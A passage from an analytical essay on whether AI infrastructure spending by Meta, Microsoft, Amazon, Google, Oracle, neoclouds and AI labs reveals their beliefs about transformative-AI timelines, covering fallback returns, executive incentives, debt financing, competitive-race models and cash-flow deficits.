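- The fallback return might fall more slowly. If it fell by 0.0026 for each billion dollars instead of 0.004, a company with a 0 percent belief and a first-dollar return of $1.20 would spend about $76 billion.
- The payoff might be larger. A company with a 5 percent belief that expected $10 per dollar from transformative AI would spend $168 billion, almost as much as one with a 20 percent belief that expected $3.

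Spending is better evidence of a company's beliefs the further it exceeds what ordinary uses could plausibly support, provided the observer also has some idea of the payoff the company expects. To spend $175 billion with a 0 percent belief, a company would need a first-dollar return of $1.70. An observer might not be able to tell a return of $1.20 from one of $1.305, but could perhaps rule out $1.70.

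Changes in spending, like its level, are weak evidence about timelines. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Meta had raised its capex forecast for the year by almost $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. Meta's CFO, Susan Li, said the company had "continued to underestimate our compute needs". She mentioned both continuing advances in AI and attractive new projects its teams had found.

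An observer would want to separate changes in a company's belief from changes in its fallback return. In the example, a company that started with a 5 percent belief would spend $10 billion more if its belief rose to 6.8 percent, or if its belief stayed at 5 percent and its fallback return rose by 4 cents on the dollar. More expensive equipment can also raise a budget, as it did at Amazon.

### Attempts to infer beliefs from actual spending

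In 2025, Cahn imagined a "market-implied AGI probability" that depends on total capital spending on data centers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Companies were discussing 100 or even 250 gigawatts of new AI data centers, and he concluded that only AGI could justify the plans for the coming decade.

His reasoning is strongest for plans of that size, since existing uses would have to grow several times over to pay for them. But a plan is much weaker evidence than a purchase, because a company can announce 100 gigawatts and later build 20. Estimates of the fallback also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT's revenue was a little over $12 billion a year when Cahn wrote, and OpenAI's total revenue had reached about $50 billion a year by November 2026.

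Cahn was also surprised that spending kept rising while, as he saw it, leading AI researchers were pushing back their timelines. He took this to mean that investors had not yet caught up with the science. But spending may have been rising for another reason, such as growing sales of existing models.

A LessWrong post, *the biggest bet in history*, estimates what the industry would have to earn on $2.45 trillion of capex from 2024 to 2027, which leaves about $1.67 trillion of equipment after depreciation. With a required return of 15 percent and depreciation of 25 percent, that equipment has to bring in about $667 billion of gross profit a year, or $480 billion to $500 billion under gentler assumptions. The post predicts a bust far worse than the dot-com crash if AGI doesn't arrive.

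Even if that prediction is correct, it is weak evidence of what the buyers believe. The inference depends on the F the buyer expected when it signed the contract. A company that wrongly expects strong ordinary demand will buy without any belief in AGI and then lose money. Telecommunications companies overbuilt in the late 1990s because they overestimated the growth of internet traffic, and we can explain that mistake without supposing they expected the whole economy to be transformed.

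The most formal attempt is by Wachter and Wachter, who use capex to estimate how much AI has raised productivity. In their model, productivity in the AI sector occasionally jumps in what they call a boom. The amount of capital that companies want depends on how productive AI is now and on the chance of another boom next year. With their parameter values, and with the cost of capital held constant, the relation is approximately

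desired capital ∝ z × (1 + 0.93p)<sup>1.5</sup>

z is current productivity, and p is the yearly probability of a boom that multiplies productivity by about 2.7. A rise in either increases investment, so we can't tell from investment alone which has changed.

Wachter and Wachter deal with this by assumption. They set p close to zero until 2028, attribute all the spending from 2024 to 2027 to a boom that has already happened, and calculate the 2.7-fold gain from that. They then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom in each of the next two years. They choose that figure because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and don't derive it from the spending data.

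Their formula shows how much depends on it. Each row in this table would explain the same increase in desired capital:

| Assumed yearly chance of another boom | Productivity gain that has already happened |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7-fold |
| 10% | 2.4-fold |
| 50% | 1.5-fold |

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that if companies already expected further booms, the boom behind the present spending would be smaller than they estimate. The cost of capital is also uncertain. If investors' required return fell from 15 to 10 percent, companies would want 22 percent more capital with no change in productivity or beliefs.

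In their "moderate" scenario, no further boom arrives, and AI adds about 5 percent to GDP in total by 2030. The spending up to 2027 is still rational, because the first boom alone pays for it. Investment then falls to about $441 billion a year, from an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027. So, at least in this model, companies could spend what they are spending now without expecting transformative AI, as long as AI has already become much more productive.

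They also warn that competition can push total spending above what the companies' combined beliefs would justify. They cite 1980 work by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes most of the market. Each company invests as though it might win, although they can't all win. Such a race raises S in the threshold formula for every company, so each needs a lower probability to justify buying.

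### What executives have reason to tell investors

Outsiders can't measure the fallback well, and what executives say about it may not be reliable. Zuckerberg described his fallbacks to investors who were worried about overspending, so he had good reason to reassure them. Newsio reports that Meta's shares fell about 8 percent in extended trading that day and Microsoft's fell more than 3 percent. Alphabet's rose 6 percent even though it had also raised its capex forecast, so investors evidently weren't objecting to capex itself.

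The pressure continued in July 2026, when Meta's shares fell more than 8 percent after hours as the company reported a 55 percent rise in costs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On that day's call, analysts asked why Meta didn't earn money from its infrastructure right away, as Microsoft does by renting it out (Fortune, 2026).

Some analysts credited Meta for having alternative uses for its AI computing. Morningstar's *Meta* said this computing could create value by improving the company's ads and through the outside sales it was considering. Meta's shares rose 5 percent in October after results that Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) linked to AI spending. Share prices move for many reasons, but an executive watching these reactions would learn that it helps to present AI spending as useful to the existing business.

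An executive with a poor fallback would therefore want to call it good. If executives with good fallbacks made a statement like Zuckerberg's 95 percent of the time and those with poor ones did so 80 percent of the time, hearing it would raise the odds that the fallback is good by a factor of only about 1.2.

If executives exaggerate the fallback's value, their spending is stronger evidence about timelines than it appears. Suppose an executive tells investors that the fallback is worth $95 but privately thinks it is worth $60. The probability needed to justify the purchase is then 16.7 percent, not 2.4 percent, and the likelihood ratio in the earlier example rises from 1.7 to 4.9.

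The strength of this evidence depends on whether the executive believes the claim. An executive who sincerely overestimates a data center's value for ordinary workloads will buy it even without a strong belief about AI timelines, so the purchase remains weak evidence of such a belief, even though shareholders may lose money.

Zuckerberg's account deserves some weight. Meta's ad revenue was growing by about a quarter a year, and Li pointed out in July 2026 that earlier extra capacity had proved very valuable for Reels. Zuckerberg also volunteered that overbuilding would bring some loss and depreciation, which he would have left out if he were only promoting the spending.

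But he put no number on the loss or on the "very large amount" of computing that he said the core business could absorb, and the threshold depends on both. Meta had also opened the call with the usual warning that results might differ materially from its forward-looking statements, so a vague prediction carried little legal risk.

Executives' statements about superintelligence are no easier to take at face value. Meta was competing for AI researchers, many of whom want to work on the most ambitious projects, and Zuckerberg boasted on the same call that his new lab had the highest "talent density" in the industry. His plan to build early could appeal both to researchers who wanted to hear about superintelligence and to investors who wanted to hear about ads.

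## Which companies and which parts of the spending say more

Companies differ a lot in what else they sell and in who would pay for their computers if their main plan failed. Outsiders can see these differences, even though they can't check what executives privately expect.

| Buyer | Fallbacks for its AI capacity | What a large purchase mainly reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft | Cloud customers and their own products | Expected business demand for AI |
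| Google | Cloud customers, search and video ads, sales of its own chips | Expected business demand for AI |
| Meta | Ads and feeds, with outside sales just beginning | A wish to own leading models, once spending exceeds what ads can use |
| Oracle, neoclouds | Another tenant | Confidence that a few AI companies will pay their rent |
| AI labs | Current customers for their models | Expected growth in their own sales, and what lenders will accept |

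### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Amazon and Google don't present their spending as a bet on superintelligence. By Fitzgerald's count, neither company used the word on its October 2026 earnings call. Jassy said AWS could become a trillion-dollar revenue business in five to ten years. AWS currently brings in $184 billion a year, so it would have to grow 40 percent a year to reach a trillion in five years, or 18 percent a year to reach it in ten.

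A trillion dollars is about 50% more than enterprises worldwide now spend on cloud infrastructure, so Jassy clearly expects enormous demand for AI. But Amazon could reach that figure by selling useful AI to ordinary businesses, and his range of dates is too wide to show when he thinks AI might transform the economy. The silence about superintelligence is weak evidence too, because cloud investors mostly want to hear about customers.

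Google has the most fallbacks, since it also sells complete TPU systems to other companies. But it has taken on risks that don't appear in its capex. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five data centers that Fluidstack, a neocloud, will lease for Anthropic's use. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying, so a slump at Anthropic could cost Google money on data centers it doesn't own.

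Microsoft still pays for its buildout from its own operations, as Ehsan (2026) shows in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in $58 billion and it spent $39.4 billion on capital projects. With $677 billion of signed contracts, Microsoft would have reason to spend that much even if its executives thought transformative AI was decades away.

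### Meta

Meta could use its AI data centers for advertising, which is very profitable, but it has almost no business outside advertising to use the remaining capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, its apps earned $59.4 billion from ads and $1 billion from everything else, mainly paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. Its sales of computing or AI services are very small and would have to grow a lot to absorb much of a year's capex.

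On Meta's July call, Zuckerberg said a "substantial amount" of the company's computing goes to training models so that it can be a leading lab. Advertising can't fully explain that share, because Meta could improve its feeds with smaller models or with models bought from competitors. It already buys AI tokens from other companies, and Li listed their cost among the reasons Meta's expenses had risen.

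The lab's budget therefore shows that Meta highly values having its own frontier models. Zuckerberg may want them because he expects superintelligence soon or because he doesn't want Meta's next products to depend on a rival, and the budget would be much the same in either case.

### Oracle and the neoclouds

Oracle has an older database and software business, but in AI it mainly rents data centers to other companies. In a November 2026 statement, Oracle said it had raised all the money it needed to fulfill its contract with OpenAI. Its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its Astra model, was nearly complete. Oracle expected Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks to reach its next gigawatt-scale campus, Shackelford, within weeks.

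Oracle's executives can approve these sites without a view on transformative AI, as long as they believe OpenAI will pay. The risk that it won't is substantial, since its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter exceeded its revenue. If OpenAI left, Oracle would have to find another AI company, because conventional databases could fill very little of a gigawatt campus.

Neoclouds are in a similar position, often with less to fall back on. Fluidstack pays rent to the owners of its five data centers and collects rent from Anthropic. Its commitment is secondhand evidence because it reflects Anthropic's expectations and Fluidstack's opinion of Anthropic's creditworthiness.

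### AI labs

Spending by a lab without a large older business should be the strongest evidence of what a company expects from AI, because such a lab has the fewest other uses for the computing. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. An observer could easily have concluded that only transformative AI would justify such a plan.

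By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, nearly the size of the whole plan, from customers paying for existing models. Anthropic may simply have forecast its own sales better than outsiders did, which it could do without expecting AI to transform the economy.

Borrowing weakens the inference further. Investors have agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can take the racks, and the chipmaker Broadcom will cover part of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders have put another $15.2 billion into the five Fluidstack sites.

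A buyer that risks little of its own money needs less confidence. In the earlier threshold example, a company with a $20 fallback needed a 28.6 percent probability of transformative AI to justify a $100 purchase. Suppose lenders supply $80 of the price and can claim only the computers if the plan fails. Ignoring interest, the company risks $20 for a possible gain of $200 and needs a probability of only 9 percent.

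The lenders bear most of the loss. Those who lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection receive 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected part of the debt. If they expected to lose everything in a default, the extra interest would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.5 percent a year, or 12 percent over the five-year lease. If they expected to recover half, it would compensate them for a risk of about 5 percent a year.

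So even the least protected lenders seem to think that Anthropic will probably keep paying. They have no reason to bet on more than that, because they earn the same 8.5 percent whether AI transforms the economy or just sells well.

### Which parts are most specific to frontier AI

The same company can buy things that reveal almost nothing and things that reveal a good deal. This table ranks them from the most general to the most specific. (A power option is a right, bought cheaply now, to take a grid connection later.)

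| Part of the spending | Who else could use it | What buying it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power options | Almost any large user of electricity | Very little about AI timelines |
| Building shells | Other data center operators | Demand for computing over decades |
| Standard accelerators | Recommender systems and customers of today's AI models | Strong AI demand for about five years |
| Very large training networks | Few companies besides frontier labs | A plan to train bigger models soon |
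| Remote campuses with one tenant | Another lab with similar needs | Confidence in that tenant |
| Capacity past the absorption limit | Nobody who would pay its full cost | An expectation of far more AI demand than exists today |

Most of the money goes to accelerators, which are in the middle of this list. The training network is too small a part of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus to stand out in a company's capex. The last row would be the best evidence, but no company reports how much of its capacity exceeds the absorption limit.

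Training networks also have the shortest useful life in their intended role. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* reports that industry experts say nobody will ever train a frontier model in the same data center twice, because the largest clusters will have grown by the end of the first run. That is too strong as a general rule, since an owner can expand a site or use it for smaller models. But someone who pays for the largest possible network probably intends to use it within a couple of years.

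Even a lab with that intention need not believe in transformative AI. It only needs to expect that its next model will attract enough customers to cover the cost of training it.

### A specialized site in Louisiana

Meta's Hyperion project is a good example of the specific end of the list. The complex, in rural Louisiana, is about two gigawatts, ten times the power of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, and Meta will be the only tenant. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80 percent of the joint venture building it. The venture borrowed about $27 billion for the project, which is expected to cost about $30 billion.

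Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) attributes the lenders' enthusiasm to a special guarantee. Meta has signed five four-year leases, starting in 2029, and can give up part of the site at each renewal. If it does, the owners will sell that part, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price.

The guarantee leaves Meta with much of the risk that the site would be worth little in another use. The lenders' willingness to finance it therefore shows that they trust Meta's credit, but is weak evidence of what anyone else would pay for a two-gigawatt data center in rural Louisiana. They still charged 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds.

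Meta accepted that extra cost partly to keep the debt off its balance sheet, but it also got the right to start leaving in 2033. A company certain it would need the site until 2049 would have had less reason to pay for that right.

The $30 billion is also the smaller part of the site's full cost. At Van Nieuwerburgh's rates, two gigawatts of buildings and power equipment would cost $26 billion, so the project's budget probably excludes most of the computing equipment. Filling the site with that equipment would cost roughly another $56 billion. Hyperion shows that Meta expects to need a lot of AI computing from 2029, but Meta can wait for several more years of evidence before buying most of the equipment.

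### Does only AGI explain Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave?

In 2025, Cahn sorted the big buyers into two groups. He thought Microsoft and Amazon were increasingly betting on adoption, meaning customers paying for existing models. He described Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave as "going all in", and thought that at that scale only the goal of AGI could explain their strategy.

He reasoned that AI sales were too small to repay such investment without a breakthrough. That works if every buyer needs the final payoff for itself, but two of his three companies don't.

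**Oracle**'s contract with OpenAI is a simpler explanation for its spending. Oracle expects positive free cash flow in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, which ends in May 2028, and more than $30 billion the following year. Those forecasts depend on rent from OpenAI. OpenAI may need to grow rapidly to pay it, but rapid growth in sales of AI services would be enough.

**CoreWeave** also builds for customers. According to its 2025 share prospectus, Microsoft provided 62 percent of its revenue in 2024. Much of CoreWeave's apparent conviction was therefore demand from a company that Cahn put in the adoption group. CoreWeave could still go bankrupt if its customers left, but someone can take that risk to earn ordinary profits.

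**Meta** fits his claim best, because it has no large tenant and openly describes superintelligence as its goal. When Meta announced its third-quarter results in October 2026, Zuckerberg praised "major milestones" toward "personal superintelligence for everyone". But advertising can pay for some of the computing, and Meta's executives have described several other uses for the rest. AGI plausibly explains the lab's share of the spending, but isn't needed to explain much of the remainder.

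Cahn's estimate of ordinary demand is also out of date. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at a little over $5 billion, and by May 2026 it was more than nine times that. His case is much weaker for what Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave had bought than for the far larger plans then under discussion.

### Spending to keep up with rivals

Sequoia Capital, the venture firm where Cahn is a partner, has published a different explanation. According to its essay, if the world had only one AI company, and that company knew for certain that AI would be as transformational as the internet, it would build slowly. It would wait for some revenue, see how the liquid cooling worked and choose its sites carefully, because newer models and chips might soon make its first data centers outdated.

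On this account, companies are building data centers because they believe in AI, and are building so fast because of competition. Each time Microsoft or Amazon expands, the other has more reason to expand. They are also defending their existing business in the cloud market, which the essay valued at $250 billion a year and which is now much larger. Land, power and labor are scarce, so a company that doesn't secure them now may lose them to a rival.

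A simple textbook contest shows how this muddles the evidence about beliefs. Suppose that several equal companies compete for a prize worth V, that each believes the prize will materialize with probability p, and that each one's chance of winning it equals its share of total spending. If there are n companies, their total spending settles at

pV × (n − 1) ÷ n

Five companies competing for a $1 trillion prize would spend $400 billion in total if each thought there was a 50 percent chance that the prize was real. Two companies would spend the same total if each put the chance at 80 percent. A single company would spend almost nothing, whatever it believed, because it would win anyway. An observer who sees only the total can't tell how much of it comes from the companies' confidence in the prize and how much from competition.

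*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, presents a more detailed model of this kind. In the model, a few dominant positions are worth far more than the rest, so companies invest more than the technology's benefit to society justifies. Using figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, which would make a third of the spending excessive. If demand responds less to price, the estimate rises to around three times the efficient level, and two-thirds of the spending would be excessive.

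In the model, a race can also end badly. Companies borrow to commit early, and some finance one another, for example when a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. If revenue is lower than expected, they have to sell specialized hardware that few others want. The bust is deeper after a larger boom, and the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely.

The model assumes a contest and calculates its consequences, so these figures don't prove that fear of rivals is driving the spending. Demand could also explain a lot of the hurry, since customers had already booked most of AWS's capacity for the coming year. Companies wouldn't compete this hard unless they expected AI to matter a great deal, although they could be competing for the cloud market of 2030 rather than expecting a transformed economy.

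### When capex exceeds operating cash flow

The companies can no longer pay for the spending from their existing businesses, which is the best evidence that it has outgrown what ordinary workloads could use. Through September 2026, the five hyperscalers' capex exceeded their combined operating cash flow, as Van Nieuwerburgh had projected for the full year. Ehsan puts the capex at $556.9 billion and the cash flow at $542.9 billion. A year earlier, the companies had $143.5 billion left after capital spending.

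To fund this spending, the companies cut share buybacks by 83 percent, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. Alphabet has bought back no shares in 2026 and raised about $41 billion from new shares and debt. Microsoft sold US dollar bonds for the first time since 2017, though it still had cash to spare. Arete Research expects the four largest companies to spend about $600 billion more through 2028 than their businesses generate, according to Saxena.

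Meta's free cash flow was $784 million in the second quarter. Gerut reports that it was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier.

This is good evidence of conviction, because executives who thought demand for AI might soon collapse would be unlikely to issue shares, borrow and stop buybacks to buy equipment that lasts five or six years. The companies have also accepted damage to their share prices. According to 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉* (2026), a Chinese report on the October results, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12 percent in a day, their largest fall since the company went public.

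But negative cash flow is poor evidence that a purchase has no fallback. Suppose every $100 of equipment brings in $30 a year for five years, starting the year after purchase, an annual return of about 15 percent. A company that buys $100 of equipment in the first year, $200 in the second and $400 in the third will collect only $90 in the third year, leaving it $310 short even though every purchase is profitable. If it then stopped buying, it would collect $210 a year for the next three years.

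A fast-growing company can run short of cash because of good investments, bad investments, or bets on something that hasn't happened yet. Other payments also affect the totals. Alphabet's third-quarter deficit of $9.1 billion included a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of stocking TPUs for sale. Without the fine, it would have been about $3.9 billion.

The ranking of companies by free cash flow also does not closely match what the companies seem to believe. The table shows their third-quarter figures alongside Cahn's two groups.

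| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Cahn's view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $18.6 billion | Betting on adoption |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Betting on AGI |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Not classified |
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Betting on adoption |

Amazon has by far the largest cash deficit, which is better explained by how much it is building and how quickly it expects customers to arrive than by a belief in imminent AGI. Its executives talk about AWS customers, and part of its capex goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

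### What the spending leaves open about dates

The dates that the companies and their analysts give are for cash flow. S&P Global Ratings expects six hyperscalers, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Oracle expects to start funding its own growth in its 2029 fiscal year. Both forecasts describe an ordinary investment cycle in which customers eventually pay for the equipment.

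Economic models don't settle the timing either. Wachter and Wachter start from the investment data and produce scenarios in which AI adds from 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. Most of that range comes from their assumptions about further booms, not from the data.

The mix of purchases is a better clue than total spending to when a company expects transformative AI. A company that expected it by 2028 would want chips now and would care less about buildings that open in 2029. Meta's behavior partly fits this pattern. Li said in July that Meta generally considers near-term capacity more valuable than long-term capacity, and the company has put off its server decisions for 2028 and beyond.

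The shortage of computing also explains this behavior. In late 2026, accelerators rented for more than they cost to own, so even a company with no view on superintelligence would have wanted them immediately. If rents fell below the cost of ownership and Meta kept buying at the same pace, that would be much stronger evidence that it expected something beyond today's demand.
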